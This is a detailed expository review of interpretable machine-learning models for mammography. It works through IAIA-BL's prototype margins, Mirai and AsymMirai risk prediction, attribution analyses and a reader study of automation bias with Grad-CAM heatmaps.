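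A convolutional network turns the crop, which is 224 × 224 pixels, into a grid of 14 × 14 cells with 512 numbers in each. The model compares every cell with 11 prototypes. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, which the training procedure copies from one cell of a training image, so a radiologist can look at the patch it came from. Four prototypes represent circumscribed margins, three indistinct ones and four spiculated ones. The similarity between a cell and a prototype is:

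s = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here d is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, d = 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and d = 1 gives 0.69.

Each prototype therefore has its own map of 196 similarities. It looks like an ordinary heatmap but comes with a margin type and a training example. In one mass that Barnett and colleagues show, the right side of the border resembled an indistinct prototype and the left side resembled circumscribed ones. A single heatmap for "cancer" would not have shown this difference.

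The model reduces each map to one number by averaging the nine highest of its 196 similarities (the top 5%). Its predecessor, ProtoPNet, uses only the highest. Suppose one cell of healthy tissue matches a spiculated prototype with a similarity of 4.6 and all the others are at 0.1. ProtoPNet's score is 4.6, while the average of the top nine is (4.6 + 8 × 0.1)/9 = 0.6. A border with spicules in nine cells, each with a similarity of 2, scores 2 by either method. Averaging therefore favours a feature that extends along the border over a single chance match.

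When Barnett and colleagues first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms, it classified margins accurately, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. They therefore had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. During training, they penalized any prototype that responded outside the marked part, or that responded at all to a mass with a different type of margin.

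### One case through the published equation

The model adds up the 11 similarities with positive and negative weights to get a score for each type of margin. A second step turns the three scores into a malignancy score and a probability:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability = σ((malignancy score − 155)/100), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Barnett and colleagues fitted this second step separately, after training on margins had finished, so that the malignancy labels could not influence how the model classified margins.

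Suppose a mass has a similarity of 3 to each of the four spiculated prototypes and 1 to each of the other seven. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own margin type and −1 for the other two, so the spiculated score is 12 − 4 − 3 = 5, the circumscribed score is 4 − 12 − 3 = −11, and the indistinct score is 3 − 12 − 4 = −13. The malignancy score is 176 + 130 + 30 = 336, and the probability is σ(1.81) = 0.86. The table adds two masses, each resembling one of the other margin types just as strongly.

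| Margin the mass resembles | Circumscribed score | Indistinct score | Spiculated score | Malignancy score | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 5 | −13 | −11 | −16 | 0.15 |
| Indistinct | −9 | 1 | −9 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Spiculated | −11 | −13 | 5 | 336 | 0.86 |

A radiologist who thinks that the apparent spicules are normal tissue crossing behind the mass can lower the similarity to the spiculated prototypes from 3 to 1 and repeat the calculation. The three scores become −3, −5 and −3, the malignancy score falls to 80, and the probability falls from 0.86 to 0.32. A Grad-CAM map over the same border would not give her any scores to change and recalculate.

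She can also dispute the equation itself, which counts a high indistinct score as evidence against cancer, although radiologists regard indistinct margins as suspicious. In the table, the indistinct mass still gets a higher probability than the circumscribed one, because a circumscribed score counts even more strongly against cancer. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes an indistinct margin as moderately raising the likelihood of malignancy, which does not match the negative sign in the equation. Readers can notice this mismatch only because the model's weights are visible.

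The explanation is still incomplete at the first step, because a radiologist can see that the model matched a patch of border to a prototype but not how the two are alike. The match is a distance between two lists of 512 numbers, and it could reflect the spicules, the brightness or the texture of the surrounding tissue.

### Results on 78 images

Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on the same mammograms. They used Grad-CAM to produce heatmaps for VGG-16.

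| Measure | IAIA-BL | VGG-16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the margin (AUC, 78 images) | 0.951 | 0.947 | Not tested |
| Predicting malignancy (AUC, 75 images) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Activation precision, whole lesion | 0.94 | 0.45 | Not applicable |
| Activation precision, marked part of the margin | 0.41 | 0.21 | Not applicable |

With so few images, the differences in AUC are well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's malignancy result runs from 0.74 to 0.94, which includes the figures for both VGG-16 and the radiologists. The radiologists had more information than the models, but they worked on consumer-grade monitors and do not normally estimate a probability of cancer. The comparison still suggests that predicting malignancy from three margin scores alone reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all.

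Activation precision is the proportion of the highlighted area, here the top 5% of pixels, that lies inside the relevant region. Barnett and colleagues divide by the highlighted area rather than the area of the region because a prototype may detect a feature present in only part of a margin. Its score should not fall because the rest of the margin is not highlighted.

The advantage over Grad-CAM is smaller than it looks in the table. Moffett and colleagues found a bug in the original VGG-16 model, and after they corrected it, Grad-CAM's precision on the same hospital's images was 0.64 instead of 0.45. The training penalty also pushed IAIA-BL toward the regions that score well on this measure, while VGG-16 had no such penalty.

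A precision of 0.41 means 59% of the highlight fell outside the part of the margin the radiologist had marked. The model's resolution may explain some of this, because each cell is 16 pixels wide and a border can be much thinner. This is better than Grad-CAM's precision of 0.21, but a radiologist would still have to work out which part of the highlight mattered.

The measure also counts only prototypes of the correct margin type. If the model mistakes a spiculated margin for a circumscribed one, the circumscribed prototypes that caused the mistake do not affect its activation precision. This resembles the practice Rudin criticised of showing explanations only for the correct label.

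### Masses that the model cannot explain

The dataset contained 1,136 images of masses, and IAIA-BL handles the margin types of only 516 of them:

| Margin | Images | Used by IAIA-BL |
|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 171 | Yes |
| Indistinct | 220 | Yes |
| Spiculated | 125 | Yes |
| Obscured | 579 | No |
| Microlobulated (with small, shallow lobes) | 41 | No |

Barnett and colleagues left out microlobulated margins because there were too few examples, and obscured margins because they are weak evidence about malignancy and usually mean that the patient needs more imaging. The second reason is clinically sensible, but obscured masses made up half of the dataset. The model cannot classify a margin as obscured, so it would divide the probability for such a mass among the three types it can predict and present the most similar prototypes as usual.

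IAIA-BL fully explains how it gets from margin scores to a probability, but it doesn't use a mass's shape or density or the patient's age, which a radiologist would want to weigh when considering a biopsy. It also doesn't cover calcifications, which Barnett and colleagues expect to be harder because their forms are more varied and their groups differ greatly in size.

In one published error, the model classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed. It highlighted the upper part of the border, which was sharp, and matched it to circumscribed prototypes, but it did not detect the spicules along the lower part. A radiologist who checked only whether the highlight was in a sensible place would have accepted it, because it was on a part of the margin that really was circumscribed. The radiologist would have found the mistake by also checking how the model had assessed the rest of the border. The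 explanation makes that check easier because it shows which margin type the model identified and where.

### Why 5% and 95% lead to the same biopsy

Barnett and colleagues point out that a 5% and a 95% probability of malignancy both lead to a recommendation of biopsy, because both are above the 2% threshold. A model that raises its estimate from 30% to 80% may be right, but the patient is still sent for biopsy. To spare a patient the biopsy, radiologists need evidence strong enough to bring their own estimate below 2%.

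To lower the probability of malignancy from 30% to 2%, the odds have to fall from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.020. That is a factor of 21, so the radiologist needs a finding that is 21 times as common in benign masses as in malignant ones. Starting from 5%, a factor of 2.6 would be enough. If a heatmap highlights benign and malignant masses equally often, a correct highlight has a factor of 1 and does not change her estimate. A margin that is sharp all the way round has a factor well above 1.

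Barnett and colleagues conclude that a model must describe its reasons if it is to alter clinical management. That seems right, but a stated reason may still be too weak to justify the change. Moffett and colleagues report results for the original test images with IAIA-BL's cut-off set at a probability of 0.03, close to the biopsy threshold. The model put 30 of the 78 images below the cut-off, and 6 of those 30 showed cancer. A radiologist who skipped the biopsy because of such a low estimate would have accepted a 20% risk of cancer.

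All the masses in the dataset had a tissue diagnosis, so radiologists had presumably already found most of them suspicious. Estimates learned from these patients may not apply to women whose radiologist is still choosing between a biopsy and a follow-up mammogram.

Adding more kinds of evidence does not easily solve this. *Explainable machine learning for breast mass characterization and malignancy risk stratification* combines structured features from tomosynthesis with blood markers. Even in the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk, 2.5% of the masses were malignant, still above the threshold. The paper does not directly compare the model with a strategy based on BI-RADS alone, so it is unclear whether the extra features improve on what radiologists already do.

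### The right place and the wrong margin

Moffett and colleagues tested IAIA-BL on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms. Pesapane and colleagues count this as one of only two studies in their review that tested explanations on data from elsewhere.

| Test images | Classifying the margin (AUC) | Activation precision, whole lesion |
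|---|---|---|
| Duke University, where the model was developed | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Emory University | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| iCAD (spiculated margins only) | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The highlights stayed on the masses while the margin classification became much worse. For indistinct margins at Emory, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The AUC for malignancy there was 0.74 in the paper's comparison between hospitals but 0.84 in another passage. At iCAD, the malignancy AUC was uninformative because all but two of the masses were malignant.

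Different labelling may explain part of the drop. One radiologist labelled all the margins at Duke, but several labelled them at each of the other sites, and radiologists often disagree about margins. The boxes around the masses were also looser at Emory, which makes high activation precision easier to achieve. VGG-16 lost accuracy similarly, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.72, so the cause is probably not specific to prototypes.

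Moffett and colleagues' results support their conclusion that interpretability can generalise even when performance does not, but only if interpretability means highlighting the right place. An accurate highlight is useful to an engineer because it rules out the background as the reason for the poor results. But a radiologist at Emory who wanted to know what kind of margin the mass had would have got an unreliable answer. She could compare the mass with the prototypes and reject a bad match, but she would be doing the work the model was supposed to help with.

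### Whether a radiologist needs help with the margin

One could reply that a heatmap doesn't need to describe the margin, because a radiologist has years of training in judging margins and can do so herself once the software shows her the mass. The Duke radiologists' AUC of 0.91 for malignancy, against 0.84 for IAIA-BL, is consistent with this.

However, radiologists agree only moderately about margins. Researchers measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

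κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Barnett and colleagues cite three studies of agreement between radiologists on mammographic margins, with kappas of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.61 to 0.65. If two radiologists would agree on 40% of masses by chance, a kappa of 0.58 means they agree on about 75%. They would describe the margins of about one mass in four differently, and for some of those masses one radiologist would call the margin circumscribed and the other would call it suspicious.

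IAIA-BL's kappa with the radiologist who labelled the test images was 0.74, which Barnett and colleagues describe as higher than the agreement between radiologists. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on the same radiologist's labels, while the radiologists in the earlier studies had not trained on each other's. The results from Emory and iCAD suggest that the model had partly learned one expert's habits. So there is good evidence that radiologists could benefit from a second opinion on margins, but not that this model can provide one outside the hospital where it was developed.

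The reply also leaves out what the radiologist needs when she and the software disagree. Suppose she judges a margin to be circumscribed and the model gives a cancer score of 0.9. Her training can't tell her what the model responded to. If it was spicules along one part of the border, she should look there again. If it was the brightness of the mass, she may reasonably discount the score. A heatmap over the mass doesn't show which it was, so she has to trust the score or ignore it.

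A less experienced reader would probably gain more from an explanation of the margin. Barnett and colleagues suggest testing the model with general radiologists as well as specialists. None of the studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed had tested explanations with readers.

### Finer prototypes

Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *FPN-IAIA-BL* that the original model's prototypes often covered more than the margin, and sometimes the whole lesion, so users had to analyse the margin themselves. Their group, which overlaps with the original one, built a successor that compares prototypes with the image at several resolutions, from a 14 × 14 grid to a 56 × 56 grid.

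The successor also scores similarity differently, which discourages prototypes that respond to everything. The score is the average of the highest similarities on a map minus the average of all of them. A prototype that matches every cell with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. One that matches a short stretch of border at 0.8, with an average of 0.1 over the whole crop, scores 0.7.

The finer prototypes picked out small parts of circumscribed and spiculated margins in a way the team's radiologists found compelling, but the average AUC for classifying margins fell from 0.95 to 0.88. Yang, Kishore and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger network that is harder to train. The prototypes for indistinct margins often responded outside the lesion, perhaps because healthy breast tissue also contains soft boundaries. This problem is difficult for any method that relies on small patches,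 because a blurred edge is suspicious when it belongs to a mass, and a patch small enough to isolate the edge may leave out the mass.

### Explanations in radiologists' words

Other researchers start with a trained network and look for clinical concepts inside it. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) argue that pixel maps miss margins and poorly show breast density, which is a property of the whole breast rather than of a particular location.

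They compiled 763 concepts with two radiologists, about half of them unrelated to mammography. To label a neuron, they run a set of mammograms through the network and record how strongly the neuron responds to each. Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms paired with written reports, scores how well each concept fits each image. They then label the neuron with the concept whose scores best match its responses across the mammograms.

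Networks trained on mammograms had more neurons with clinically relevant labels than networks trained on other images. Further training for a particular task strengthened some concepts, such as benign calcifications, and weakened others, such as those related to density. The labels could help an engineer find out what a network has stopped representing. They don't explain an individual patient's score, because a network can contain a neuron for spiculated margins that has little effect on its output. The labels also depend on how well Mammo-CLIP matches the words to image features.

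Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, tested whether the concepts inside Mammo-CLIP affect its predictions. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the 2,048 activations at each image location into 16,384 values, most of them zero. He ranked these values by how active they were in images with and without a given finding. In several cases, the AUC nearly returned to its original level when he kept as few as ten of the top values and set the rest to zero. Setting more than ten of the top values to zero lowered the AUC sharply.

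Some of the influential values were unrelated to lesions. One responded to a background region and stayed active whether or not the image contained suspicious calcifications. In the model Nakka trained further, the top ten values have average localisation scores of about 0.17 for masses and 0.11 for suspicious calcifications, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scores are poor, and they do not support his statement that the values for calcifications matched the annotated regions well and those for masses only weakly.

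Nakka's concepts are the presence of a mass and of suspicious calcifications. A radiologist who is considering a biopsy usually already knows whether these are present. To help her, the method would have to find separate values for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated margins, and show that changing those values changes the cancer score.

*Reading the Mask* (2026) takes a more direct approach in breast MRI, measuring an outline of the lesion and converting the measurements into BI-RADS terms. The method uses the scan and the outline to compute eight of the 14 entries in the reporting sequence, including shape, margin and size. It assigns a margin only if the finding is a mass, since other findings have no clear border. It uses numerical definitions from BI-RADS where they exist and otherwise derives cut-offs from outlines drawn by experts.

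A similar record for a mammogram could describe the mass's margin, which a heatmap does not, and a radiologist could check each measurement against the image. But the record describes the lesion, not a model's reasons. If a separate classifier gave the same mass a score of 0.9, a record that correctly called the margin spiculated would not show whether the classifier had used the spicules.

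## Explaining risk predictions when there is no lesion to mark

A radiologist can check a detection heatmap against a lesion in the image, but when a model predicts cancer up to five years ahead, she usually has nothing to check against because the cancer may not exist yet. The model may rely on dense tissue throughout both breasts, a difference between them, or a change since the last examination. Risk prediction also informs different decisions than detection does, such as how often a woman should have a mammogram and whether she needs more advanced imaging as well.

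The place where cancer later appears is therefore a poor standard for judging these explanations. Suppose a model gives a woman a high five-year risk because both breasts are dense, and four years later she has cancer in the left one. A faithful heatmap would cover the dense tissue on both sides, and the Pointing Game could easily count it as a miss.

At short horizons, predicting risk is hard to separate from detecting cancer. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* reports that Mirai, a widely studied risk model, was not designed to detect lesions but was trained on screening populations that included cancers found at screening. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* used Mirai's one-year score much as a detector's score might be used. The study treated the top 10% of scores as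 high-risk, with about 60 cancers expected per 1,000 women in that group.

### From four images to five risk scores

Mirai takes the four standard views from one examination and predicts the risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. Its developers trained it on 210,819 examinations from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes its four stages: an image encoder, an image aggregator, a risk-factor predictor and an additive-hazard layer.

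The encoder, a ResNet-18, turns each view into a grid with 512 channels. Mirai keeps only the highest value in each channel (Ramwala, 2025, *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography*), so it passes 512 numbers per view to the aggregator. The aggregator is a transformer, a network that can combine its inputs very flexibly, and it merges the numbers from all four views. The risk-factor predictor estimates clinical risk factors from the merged output. The last layer adds an amount of zero or more for each further year, so the five-year risk can never be lower than the one-year risk.

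The encoder processes each view separately, so any comparison between the breasts has to happen in the transformer. A heatmap over one view can show which parts of the image contributed to the encoder's 512 numbers for that view, but not how the transformer used them.

In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) ran Mirai on datasets with images of only one breast. Because Mirai requires images of both, they filled in the missing side with a mirror image, and all the risk scores were low. They then mirrored the images in complete examinations, and Mirai again predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed action. They concluded that Mirai relies on differences between the breasts.

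The mirroring test shows that removing the differences between the breasts is enough to lower the score, but not that those differences produce the score on their own. A model that multiplied asymmetry by density would also give every mirrored examination a low score. Two perfectly matching breasts are unlike anything in the training data, so the test raises the same doubt as masking a mammogram with grey.

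### How AsymMirai compares the breasts

Donnelly and colleagues built AsymMirai to predict risk from left-right differences alone. It keeps Mirai's encoder and replaces everything after it with a short calculation. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that borrows the idea, writes the comparison at each grid position (h, w) as:

D(h, w) = √( Σ_c [L_c(h, w) − R_c(h, w)]² )

L and R are the encoder's features for the left and right breast, and c runs over the channels. The software first flips R so that matching regions line up. After computing D, it takes the largest value in each view. In AsymMirai, the region with this value is called the prediction window. The risk score is the average of the largest values from the craniocaudal and oblique views.

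The table works through one oblique view with only two channels and three regions:

| Region | Left breast | Right breast, flipped | Difference | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the nipple | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| Upper outer breast | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| Near the chest wall | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The region behind the nipple becomes the prediction window. If the largest difference in the craniocaudal view is 0.3, the risk score is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4. Donnelly and colleagues classify scores from 0.25 to 0.50 as moderate risk. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which rebuilds AsymMirai on a different encoder, describes a trainable layer between the differences and the scores, so that training can give some differences more weight than others.

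AsymMirai displays D as a heatmap over the two breasts and draws a red box around the prediction window. The map is faithful because it shows the numbers from which the model computes the score. A radiologist can also use the map to discount a prediction. For one 73-year-old woman who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai gave a high score because one view was poorly positioned, and the researchers found the problem from the red box.

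The region near the chest wall has the strongest features in the table but adds nothing to the score, because both breasts have them. Density that is equal on both sides therefore cannot raise the score by itself. Swapping the breasts would leave D unchanged in the formula above, so the map shows where they differ but not which one is abnormal. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) addresses this by separately predicting which breast the cancer will be in.

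### Accuracy beside Mirai's

The AsymMirai study included 210,067 examinations from 81,824 patients, but it compared AsymMirai with Mirai on a validation group of 16,314 patients. Fewer of these patients had enough follow-up for the longer prediction periods. A patient counted as positive at five years if she was diagnosed with cancer within five years, and as negative if she had a clear screening examination at least five years later.

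| Horizon | Patients | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 10,523 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 6,807 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

A direct test on the same examinations found that AsymMirai's AUC was significantly lower than Mirai's at every horizon, although Donnelly and colleagues describe the loss as slight and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. At one year, AsymMirai's AUC is 0.29 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, which is 85% of Mirai's 0.34 margin. At five years, its margin is 0.16, or 76% of Mirai's 0.21.

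Both models do best at one year, but some of those cancers may already be visible on the mammogram, so Donnelly and colleagues call the validity of the one-year figure debatable. An earlier evaluation of Mirai had included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem. Leaving those mammograms out lowered its five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71.

### When the highlighted region stays in the same place

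Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether the prediction window stayed in the same place between examinations, since they expected that a persistent difference might be an early abnormality. In women whose window moved by no more than 40% of its own size, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for everyone. A 40% shift is 20 × 24 mm, so the window is about 50 × 60 mm, much larger than most lesions a radiologist would outline.

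The AUC of 0.92 comes from only 183 women. Of the 549 women with a stable window, five (0.9%) developed cancer, compared with 2.6% in the whole dataset. An AUC based on at most five cancers could change a lot with one or two more. In four of the five women, the window was on or next to where the cancer later appeared, which supports the original idea. But Donnelly and colleagues report that most women with a stable window were at very low risk and simply had breasts that changed little.

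A stable highlight can therefore mean a persistent abnormality or an ordinary difference that has been there for years. *VMRA-MaR* adopts the 40% threshold, treats a region that stays within it as persistently abnormal, and gives that region more weight in the risk score. That rule may help when the difference is large, but stability alone was more often a good sign in the AsymMirai data. A radiologist would need to see the earlier images to tell which case applies.

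### What AsymMirai leaves unexplained in Mirai

AsymMirai's heatmap explains AsymMirai's own predictions, but it explains Mirai's only to the extent that the two models use the same evidence in the same way. Their similar AUCs do not establish that they do. The correlation between their scores was 0.68 to 0.70. Squaring the correlation shows that a linear fit to AsymMirai's scores accounts for 47% to 49% of the variation in Mirai's, leaving about half unexplained.

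Even the explained half may overstate how well AsymMirai explains Mirai. The two models share an encoder and predict the same outcome, so their scores would correlate to some extent even if only one of them compared the breasts. Donnelly and colleagues trained AsymMirai on cancer diagnoses, not on Mirai's scores. *Mammo-FM* trains its version partly to reproduce Mirai's five-year predictions, which should give a closer copy, though that copy could still reach its scores by different steps.

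A 60-year-old woman had implants in both breasts, but an implant was missing from one of the four views. AsymMirai treated this as an asymmetry and predicted moderate risk, while Mirai placed her in the 20th percentile. If a clinic used Mirai for the score and AsymMirai to explain it, her radiologist would see a highlighted region that did not match her low score. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain Mirai's prediction when the two models disagree, except to say that it is not based on localised asymmetry alone.

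AsymMirai also produces a single score for all five horizons, whereas Mirai produces one for each. If Mirai uses different evidence to predict risk at one year than at five, AsymMirai cannot represent that difference.

### Attribution heterogeneity and the time to cancer

*Longitudinal interpretability of deep learning based breast cancer risk prediction* (Klaneček, 2025) studied how Mirai's evidence varies with the time to cancer, and analysed Mirai itself instead of a substitute. The study used eight attribution methods and had data from 1,210 mammography examinations of women who later had a cancer found at screening, and 2,400 of women with at least ten years of follow-up. A conference abstract on the same 1,210 examinations, *Longitudinal Interpretability of Deep-Learning based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model*, describes the simplest kind of attribution method, which calculates the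 gradient of the prediction with respect to every pixel in the four images.

Attribution heterogeneity is the relative difference between the attributions of the right and left breast. One way to write such a difference, with A_R and A_L for the total attribution of each breast, is:

H = (A_R − A_L) / (A_R + A_L)

If the right breast has 0.6 and the left 0.2, H is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Equal attributions give 0. An AUC then measures how well H identifies the breast with the cancer. The ranges below cover all eight methods:

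| Time from mammogram to cancer | AUC for the side of the cancer | Klaneček's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 0.85 to 0.95 | Mirai works essentially as a cancer detector |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.64 to 0.71 | Mirai appears to detect early signs of a tumour |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.51 to 0.58 | Mirai most likely uses typical breast characteristics, such as density |

Because eight methods agree, the decline is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. Pesapane and colleagues describe it as a shift from focal, lesion-like evidence to global features of the breast. That description goes slightly beyond what H measures, because H compares only the total attribution in each breast, not how it is spread. H is 0 if each breast has one small bright spot, and also if both have an even glow. An AUC near 0.5 shows that attribution no longer tends to be higher on the side of the future cancer. This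 would be expected if the model relied on density, but also if it relied on small features unrelated to the cancer.

Ramwala found some features of the second kind in a study of 212 examinations from 68 women who were diagnosed with cancer within five years. His method, FOCUS, removes a region by setting its features to negative infinity after the encoder has processed the image, so the mammogram itself does not need to be masked with a grey patch. Mirai then takes its highest values from other regions, and the change in the risk score measures what the removed region contributed.

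Localised features drove most of Mirai's predictions in these women, and removing the site of the later cancer significantly affected them. But in one mammogram the most influential patch showed overlapping blood vessels. In another, taken five years before the cancer was visible, it showed a sharp border between dense and less dense tissue. The border is both a local feature and a product of the breast's density, so some evidence for a long-term prediction may be both focal and global.

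### Benign calcifications as evidence of risk

Klaneček's analysis concerns the location of the evidence, but a radiologist would also want to know what the evidence is. *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features in the Mirai Mammographic Breast Cancer* (2025) matched Mirai's 512 learned features with findings on 29,374 screening examinations from 10,415 women. The researchers selected 18 features linked to calcifications and 18 linked to masses, and built a reduced model from each set.

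| Task | Mirai | Calcification features only | Mass features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year, all screening examinations (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Cancer within 5 years, excluding cancers in the first six months (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

For the long-term prediction, 18 features performed as well as the full model, as far as the test could detect. They are nearly sufficient to reproduce Mirai's accuracy over the whole group, but not necessarily its scores for individual women.

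A radiologist who reviewed the calcification features confirmed that Mirai uses benign calcifications to predict risk. Highlighting them would be a false alarm in a detection model, but may be correct in a risk model if they carry real information about future risk. Comparing the risk model's highlight with a box drawn around a cancer can't show whether it is correct.

The finding also complicates one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples. A 65-year-old woman had benign microcalcifications in both breasts and did not develop cancer. AsymMirai gave her a moderate score and Mirai put her in the 95th percentile. The researchers count both as mistakes caused by the calcifications. But most women at high risk do not get cancer within five years, so her outcome does not show that the calcifications were misleading evidence.

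### What a display would have to include

A heatmap of one image cannot represent a comparison, even when its attributions are correct. A model might subtract the density of a region in the right breast from the density of the matching region in the left. If one woman has densities of 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right, and another has 0.5 and 0, both score 0.5. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first woman +0.9 on the left and −0.4 on the right, and the second woman +0.5 and 0. Once the software removes negative values and rescales the rest, both heatmaps show one fully bright patch in the left breast. The radiologist can't see from the heatmap that the first woman has similar but milder tissue on the other side.

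Putting all the images into one heatmap does not fix this. *Deep learning networks find unique mammographic differences in previous negative mammograms* (Hinton, Ma and colleagues, 2019) combined the four views into a single picture and found that both small regions and broad areas could influence the classification. Such a map can mark places in both breasts, but it cannot show that one place mattered because of the other. Maps from different dates have a similar limitation. *SideAge-RiskNet* presents attribution maps for an earlier and a later examination, and the later one has stronger attribution around focal structures in the left breast. Comparing them is useful for seeing where attribution has grown, but it does not show how the tissue has changed.

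A more complete display would depend on the kind of evidence behind the score:

| Evidence behind the score | What the radiologist would need to see |
|---|---|
| Difference between the breasts | The matching regions side by side at the same scale, in both views, with the side that raises the score |
| Change over time | The same region on each date, aligned, with the score from each examination |
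| Density of the whole breast | A measured value beside the usual range for her age, because a heatmap would just colour everything |
| Benign calcifications | Their location, and a label saying that they raise the long-term risk and do not look suspicious now |
| Different evidence at different horizons | Separate explanations for the one-year and five-year risks |

Mirai and AsymMirai cannot supply the second row from a single prediction, because each takes only one examination. *STA-Risk* (2025) and similar models take several examinations and look for differences between breasts and between dates together. A clinic could also run a single-examination model on each old mammogram and plot the scores. DI Europe's *AI Mammogram Risk Scores May Improve Long-Term Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* describes a study of 54,014 women that did this and found that scores changed over time in women who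 developed cancer and remained stable in the others. ecancer's *Changes in AI mammogram risk scores over time help predict future breast* notes that the lead researcher, Constance Lehman, is also chief executive of the company Clairity. A plot of scores shows that something has changed, but clinicians would need the aligned images to see what changed.

The display should also show how much of the score the comparison accounts for. An engineer could replace the highlighted region's features with those from the other breast and run the model again. If a five-year risk of 6% fell to 3%, the asymmetry would account for three percentage points of the risk, and the radiologist would know that the remaining three came from something the side-by-side images did not show. Using the region's features from two years earlier instead would test the change over time.

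Some apparent changes will not reflect changes in the breast. Klaneček, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered mammograms and found that Mirai-style risk prediction stayed just as accurate for the group, but the predicted risk for individual women could change substantially.

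## What radiologists do with saliency maps

A heatmap can lead a radiologist to a lesion she had overlooked, help her reject wrong advice from the AI, or make that wrong advice more convincing. The studies that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed did not test these effects with readers, but other experiments did, including one led by Pesapane.

### Following wrong advice with and without a heatmap

For their 2026 paper *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists in Milan to read 200 mammography examinations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, each radiologist read every examination three times: first alone, then with a BI-RADS category suggested by an AI system, and finally with the suggestion and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one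 category without telling the radiologists.

The study measured two kinds of error. Automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, here meant following a wrong suggestion shown before the radiologist had decided. Anchoring bias meant changing a correct first assessment to match a wrong suggestion shown afterwards.

| Biased decisions | AI advice only | AI advice and heatmap |
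|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, all readers | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Automation bias, least experienced readers | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Anchoring bias, all readers | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Both rates fell by about half compared with AI advice that had no heatmap, which is the right baseline for judging what a heatmap adds. However, the figures for the least experienced readers come from only two people.

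The order of the phases is a bigger problem. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, with at least a month between sessions, and mentions no variation in their order. By the heatmap phase, the radiologists had read every examination twice and seen 60 wrong suggestions from the AI. They could have become more accurate, or more suspicious of the AI, without the heatmaps. A month's gap makes individual images harder to remember but doesn't remove the effects of practice.

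Radiologists who are suspicious of AI in general reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. On the examinations with unaltered suggestions, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, so they were still using some of the AI's advice. Comparing their accuracy on those examinations with AI advice alone and with AI advice plus heatmaps would show whether they had become more suspicious in general or better at recognising errors.

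A heatmap also probably could not have exposed these particular errors, because a mass is in the same place whether the suggested category is 3 or 4, and a Grad-CAM map can be equally bright for both. The heatmaps may only have prompted the radiologists to look at the lesion again, and an arrow might have done that just as well.

The wrong suggestions also differed from a model's own mistakes, because the researchers changed the category but presumably kept the heatmap from the model's original prediction. When a model mistakes normal tissue for a mass, its heatmap highlights that tissue and appears to support the mistake. Radiologists might find such errors harder to reject.

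The size of the effect is uncertain too. The adjusted odds ratio for automation bias was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), but the counts in the table give an unadjusted odds ratio of (32/148)/(65/115) = 0.38. Adjustment would not usually make so much difference when the same people read the same examinations in both phases. Both odds ratios are below 1, however, so they agree on the direction of the effect.

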